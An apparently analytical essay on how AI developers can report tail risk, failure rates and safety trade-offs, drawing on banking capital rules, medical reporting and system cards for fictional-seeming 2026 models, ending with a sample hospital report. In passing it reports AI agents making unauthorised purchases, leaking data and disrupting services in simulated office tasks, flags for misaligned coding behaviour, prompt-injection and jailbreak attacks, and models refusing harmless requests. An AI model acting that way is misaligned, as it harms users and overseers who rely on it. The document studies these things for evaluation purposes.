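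To draw the frontier, developers need several versions of the system with different amounts of protection. Gotoh and colleagues point out that researchers who use distributionally robust optimization often don't measure robustness, which makes it hard to answer the complaint that their methods are too cautious. With a frontier, a decision maker can see when a small rise in average loss brings a large gain in robustness. If every gain requires a large rise in average loss, the system may need redesigning. In Gotoh and colleagues' example of a seller ordering stock, contracts for returning goods improve the trade-off. For a medical assistant, the equivalent might be a pharmacist who checks the riskiest prescriptions, and the report should include that option alongside the models.

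### What banks and hospitals already do

Banks must hold capital against trading losses. In 2016, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, replaced VaR at α = 1% with expected shortfall (CVaR) at α = 2.5%, mainly because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the cut-off. (Bankers write these levels as 99% and 97.5%.) The two measures are almost equal if losses follow a bell curve, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Expected shortfall is about 11% higher than VaR if losses follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail. A bank must calibrate its estimate to the worst 12 months for its current holdings, using a record that goes back at least to 2007.

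A CVaR forecast is harder to check than a VaR forecast. To check VaR, supervisors count exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss exceeds it. Over 250 trading days, a correct model at α = 1% has 2.5 exceptions on average. A bank with up to four stays in the green zone, where the multiplier on its capital requirement is 1.5. With ten or more, it enters the red zone, where the multiplier is 2. Even this count is a weak test. A correct model has an 11% chance of at least five exceptions, while a model with twice the proper exception rate has a 44% chance of four or fewer.

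Testers compare a CVaR forecast with the average size of the worst losses. At α = 2.5%, a year of trading days has only about six of these, and one crash can dominate the average. A more basic problem, which the statistician Tilmann Gneiting highlighted in 2011, is that no scoring rule for CVaR alone rewards a forecaster for reporting the true value, as squared error does for the mean. Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that such rules exist for VaR and CVaR together. The Basel rules set capital using CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, but still test the models by counting how often losses exceed VaR.

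AI developers can copy this arrangement. If a report forecasts that 1% of answers will have a loss above 10, the developer should expect about 100 such losses in the first 10,000 answers people check. A count of 140 would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. The report should therefore state a VaR beside each CVaR, so that somebody can check the VaR after release.

Medicine offers an example of how to report performance by group. *TRIPOD+AI* (Collins and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for studies of medical prediction models, recommends that researchers report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain said in 2021 that users of medical AI should be able to see how it performs for appropriate subgroups. The same year, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray classifiers were more likely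 to label ill patients healthy when those patients were female, Black, Hispanic or under 20.

Group results need intervals even more than averages do. If a system fails on three of 200 patients in a group, the estimated failure rate is 1.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. The worst group result may also be due to chance. If 20 groups of 200 patients all have a true failure rate of 2%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will have eight or more failures, twice the expected number. Developers should name the groups before testing and check a surprising result on new patients.

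### How to word small probabilities

In 1995, British officials warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was true, but it left out the base rate, which women needed to decide whether to keep taking the pill.

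Words such as "rare" are also unreliable. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told patients on cholesterol drugs that inflammation of the pancreas was a possible side effect. Patients who read that it was rare put their chance of getting it at 18% on average, while those who read a number put it at 2.1%. European guidelines for medicines define "rare" as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, so both groups overestimated the risk, but those given a number were much closer.

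A report should state all failure rates with the same denominator, such as failures per million answers, because people can misjudge risks when the denominators differ. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people judged a cancer that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 to be riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. The report should also give the expected number of failures in the planned deployment, which is easier to picture than a probability.

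When success rates are close to 100%, it's better to report failure rates, because they make large improvements easier to see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent. In one set of tests, the share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

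In a 2020 study by van der Bles and colleagues, giving a numerical range for statistics on subjects such as unemployment reduced readers' trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning about uncertainty reduced it more. This may reassure developers who worry that intervals will make readers trust their results less.

### Common faults

Someone who picks α after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the new system. Suppose two systems are equally good and testers compare their CVaRs at five values of α, with a 5% chance of a false improvement at each. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false improvement would be 23%. Because the tails overlap, the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. Before running the tests, developers should write down α, the groups and the systems they will compare.

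Changing the comparison system has a similar effect. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi accuses Google of comparing its new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always wins.

A failure rate on the worst cases means little unless the report describes those cases. OpenAI built its main safety tests for Astra around conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Decision makers also need to know how common these conversations are. If they make up one conversation in 1,000, a 10% failure rate on them adds one failure in 10,000 answers, but if they make up one in 100, it adds one in 1,000.

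Selecting cases this way also favours the new model, Astra. OpenAI used attacker programs to write jailbreak prompts that would defeat its earlier models, and it acknowledges that this makes their low scores expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which tests whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks but doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

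Developers often report relative reductions without base rates. In its short safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but it doesn't give the number of flags for either model. If Sol had 20 flags and Astra had 10, a split at least that favourable to Astra would have about a 5% chance of occurring even if the models were equally prone to misbehave. With 2,000 and 1,000 flags, chance could not explain the difference, but about one Astra task in 54 would still have been flagged.

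A relative reduction can also depend on the setup. The system card gives the share of simulated office tasks in which the models caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without instructions on when to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% | 15.4 points |
| With these instructions, as users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% | 5.0 points |

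OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both setups. A report that gave only the first would exaggerate what users gain by switching models.

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the risk is zero. In the same tests, Astra's rate of disrupting a service was 0.0% without the instructions and 0.3% with them. Telling a model to ask for approval is unlikely to make it disrupt more services, so the 0.0% was probably luck or rounding. The table doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate might be. Six days after the release, OpenAI added warnings that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model will be reliable elsewhere.

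### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September, contain much of what an approver needs. The table compares the safety, robustness, health and office-task results in OpenAI's card with the executive summary of Anthropic's card, which is the part a busy decision maker is most likely to read.

| Information | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5, executive summary |
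|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 64.7 out of 100 on a test for clinicians, up from 60.5 | Gains in coding, mathematics and professional work, in words |
| Safe handling of harmful requests | Rates on deliberately difficult cases | Slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's on single requests |
| Over-refusal | Chart of safe handling against helpfulness on legitimate requests | Rare |
| Results of repeated attacks | 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections succeeds | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
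| Mean severity of the worst answers (CVaR) | Missing | Missing |
| Results for groups | Users under 18, in six categories | Child safety comparable to Claude Opus 5's |
| Intervals | On fixed jailbreak tests, but not on office-task failures | One difference within the margin of error |

OpenAI's chart of safe handling against helpfulness is the closest either document comes to a trade-off frontier. OpenAI says Astra improves on its predecessors on both measures, which would mean the older models were not on the frontier. But the chart plots safety as a rate, so it can't show whether the remaining failures are mild or severe.

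The result for 15 attempts gives some information about the tail, because an attacker needs only one success. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. OpenAI also tests conversations in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies, and passes the model only if it stays safe through every attempt the attacker's budget allows.

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, includes a measure called worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question. The card's table for Astra omits this measure and gives only mean scores, with an adjustment for length. Someone deciding whether to approve Astra at a hospital would learn more from seeing both the mean and worst-at-k scores.

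Anthropic's summary says that in security tests without its usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. The summary doesn't give the rates, so a reader can't tell whether this was a good trade-off. Anthropic's July summary of Claude Opus 5 similarly described its over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

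The summary is more open about a value judgement. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. To assess that choice, an outsider would need to know how many harmless requests the wider margin blocks and how many jailbreaks it stops. The same information would help in assessing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI reported adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

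### What the EU's code of practice asks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which could create systemic risks such as large cyberattacks or the spread of biological weapons. Developers who sign it must explain in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and add a safety margin for errors in their tests and weaknesses in their safeguards. They may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

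They must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement. The report must describe the safety margin, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how they reached their decision, including whether outsiders contributed. The code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

These rules require reasons that a system card can leave out, but they let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Estimates can be qualitative, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". The code doesn't require developers to report CVaR or how much a safeguard reduces average performance.

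Measurable tiers help only if readers know where the boundaries are. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, thezvi agrees with the company that its new model had not reached the second threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have changed that conclusion. If a company names the score before testing, it can't move the boundary after seeing the result.

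### A sample report

The following one-page report applies these ideas to systems A and B. The hospitals, the patient group and the test counts are invented.

*Choice of an assistant for medication questions at four hospitals*

The medical director must choose one of three options for about 50,000 staff questions a year: system A for all patients, system B for all patients, or a mixed option that uses B for patients with kidney disease and A for everyone else. The test team did not measure the current service, in which staff consult reference books, so these results can't show whether any option improves on it.

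The team ran both systems on the same 10,000 questions, chosen at random from those staff asked in March. It chose the measures and the patient group before testing. Losses are in minutes of staff time or the equivalent. An ordinary answer from A takes one minute to check, and one from B takes two. In a severe failure, A gives a wrong dose that reaches the patient, who then needs extra monitoring (a loss of 50). B's severe failures are wrong doses that a pharmacist has to correct before they reach the patient (a loss of 10).

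| Measure, with 95% interval | A | B | Mixed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.98 (1.85–2.12) | 2.16 (2.14–2.18) | 1.83 (1.72–1.95) |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 10.8 (9.5–12.2) | 3.6 (3.4–3.8) | 9.2 (8.1–10.3) |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 20.6 (18.1–23.5) | 5.2 (4.8–5.7) | 16.4 (14.2–18.6) |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 50 (see below) | 10 (see below) | 50 (see below) |
| Mean loss, kidney patients | 3.94 (3.30–4.75) | 2.48 (2.38–2.61) | 2.48 (2.38–2.61) |
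| Harmless questions refused | 3.0% (2.1–4.3%) | 8.0% (6.5–9.8%) | 3.5% (2.5–4.8%) |

Both systems failed severely on the same 200 questions, or 2%. Sixty of these were among the 1,000 questions about kidney patients. Over a year, the team expects about 1,000 severe failures under any option (870 to 1,150). With A, all of them would be wrong doses that reach patients. The mixed option would reduce the number of such doses to about 700, and B would reduce it to zero if its failures stay like those in the test. The refusal rates come from a separate set of 1,000 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The mean loss already includes the time that staff lose to refusals.

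For each option, the worst 1% of answers all had the same loss, so the sample gives no useful interval for CVaR at α = 1%. No answer had a loss above 50, but worse failures could occur in up to about three answers in 10,000, or 15 a year. The intervals assume that failures are independent and that future questions will resemble those from March. A new drug or a fault that affects all four hospitals at once could make the results much worse.

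On these measurements, the mixed option is better than A. Its mean loss is lower by 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21), and its CVaR is lower at both α = 5% and α = 10%, although it refuses slightly more harmless questions.

The choice between the mixed option and B depends on a value judgement. B would take about 740 more hours of staff time a year than the mixed option and keep about 700 more wrong doses from reaching patients. Managers decided, without consulting patients, that a wrong dose that reaches a patient is as bad as 50 lost minutes. On that scale, the mixed option has the lower mean loss. B has the lower mean loss if severe failures are more than about 1.6 times (1.3 to 1.9) as bad as the scale assumes. The test team makes no recommendation on this point. The director should record the value chosen and the reasons for it.

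Pharmacists will count severe failures every month. The team expects about 83, and the director should reopen the decision if there are more than 110.
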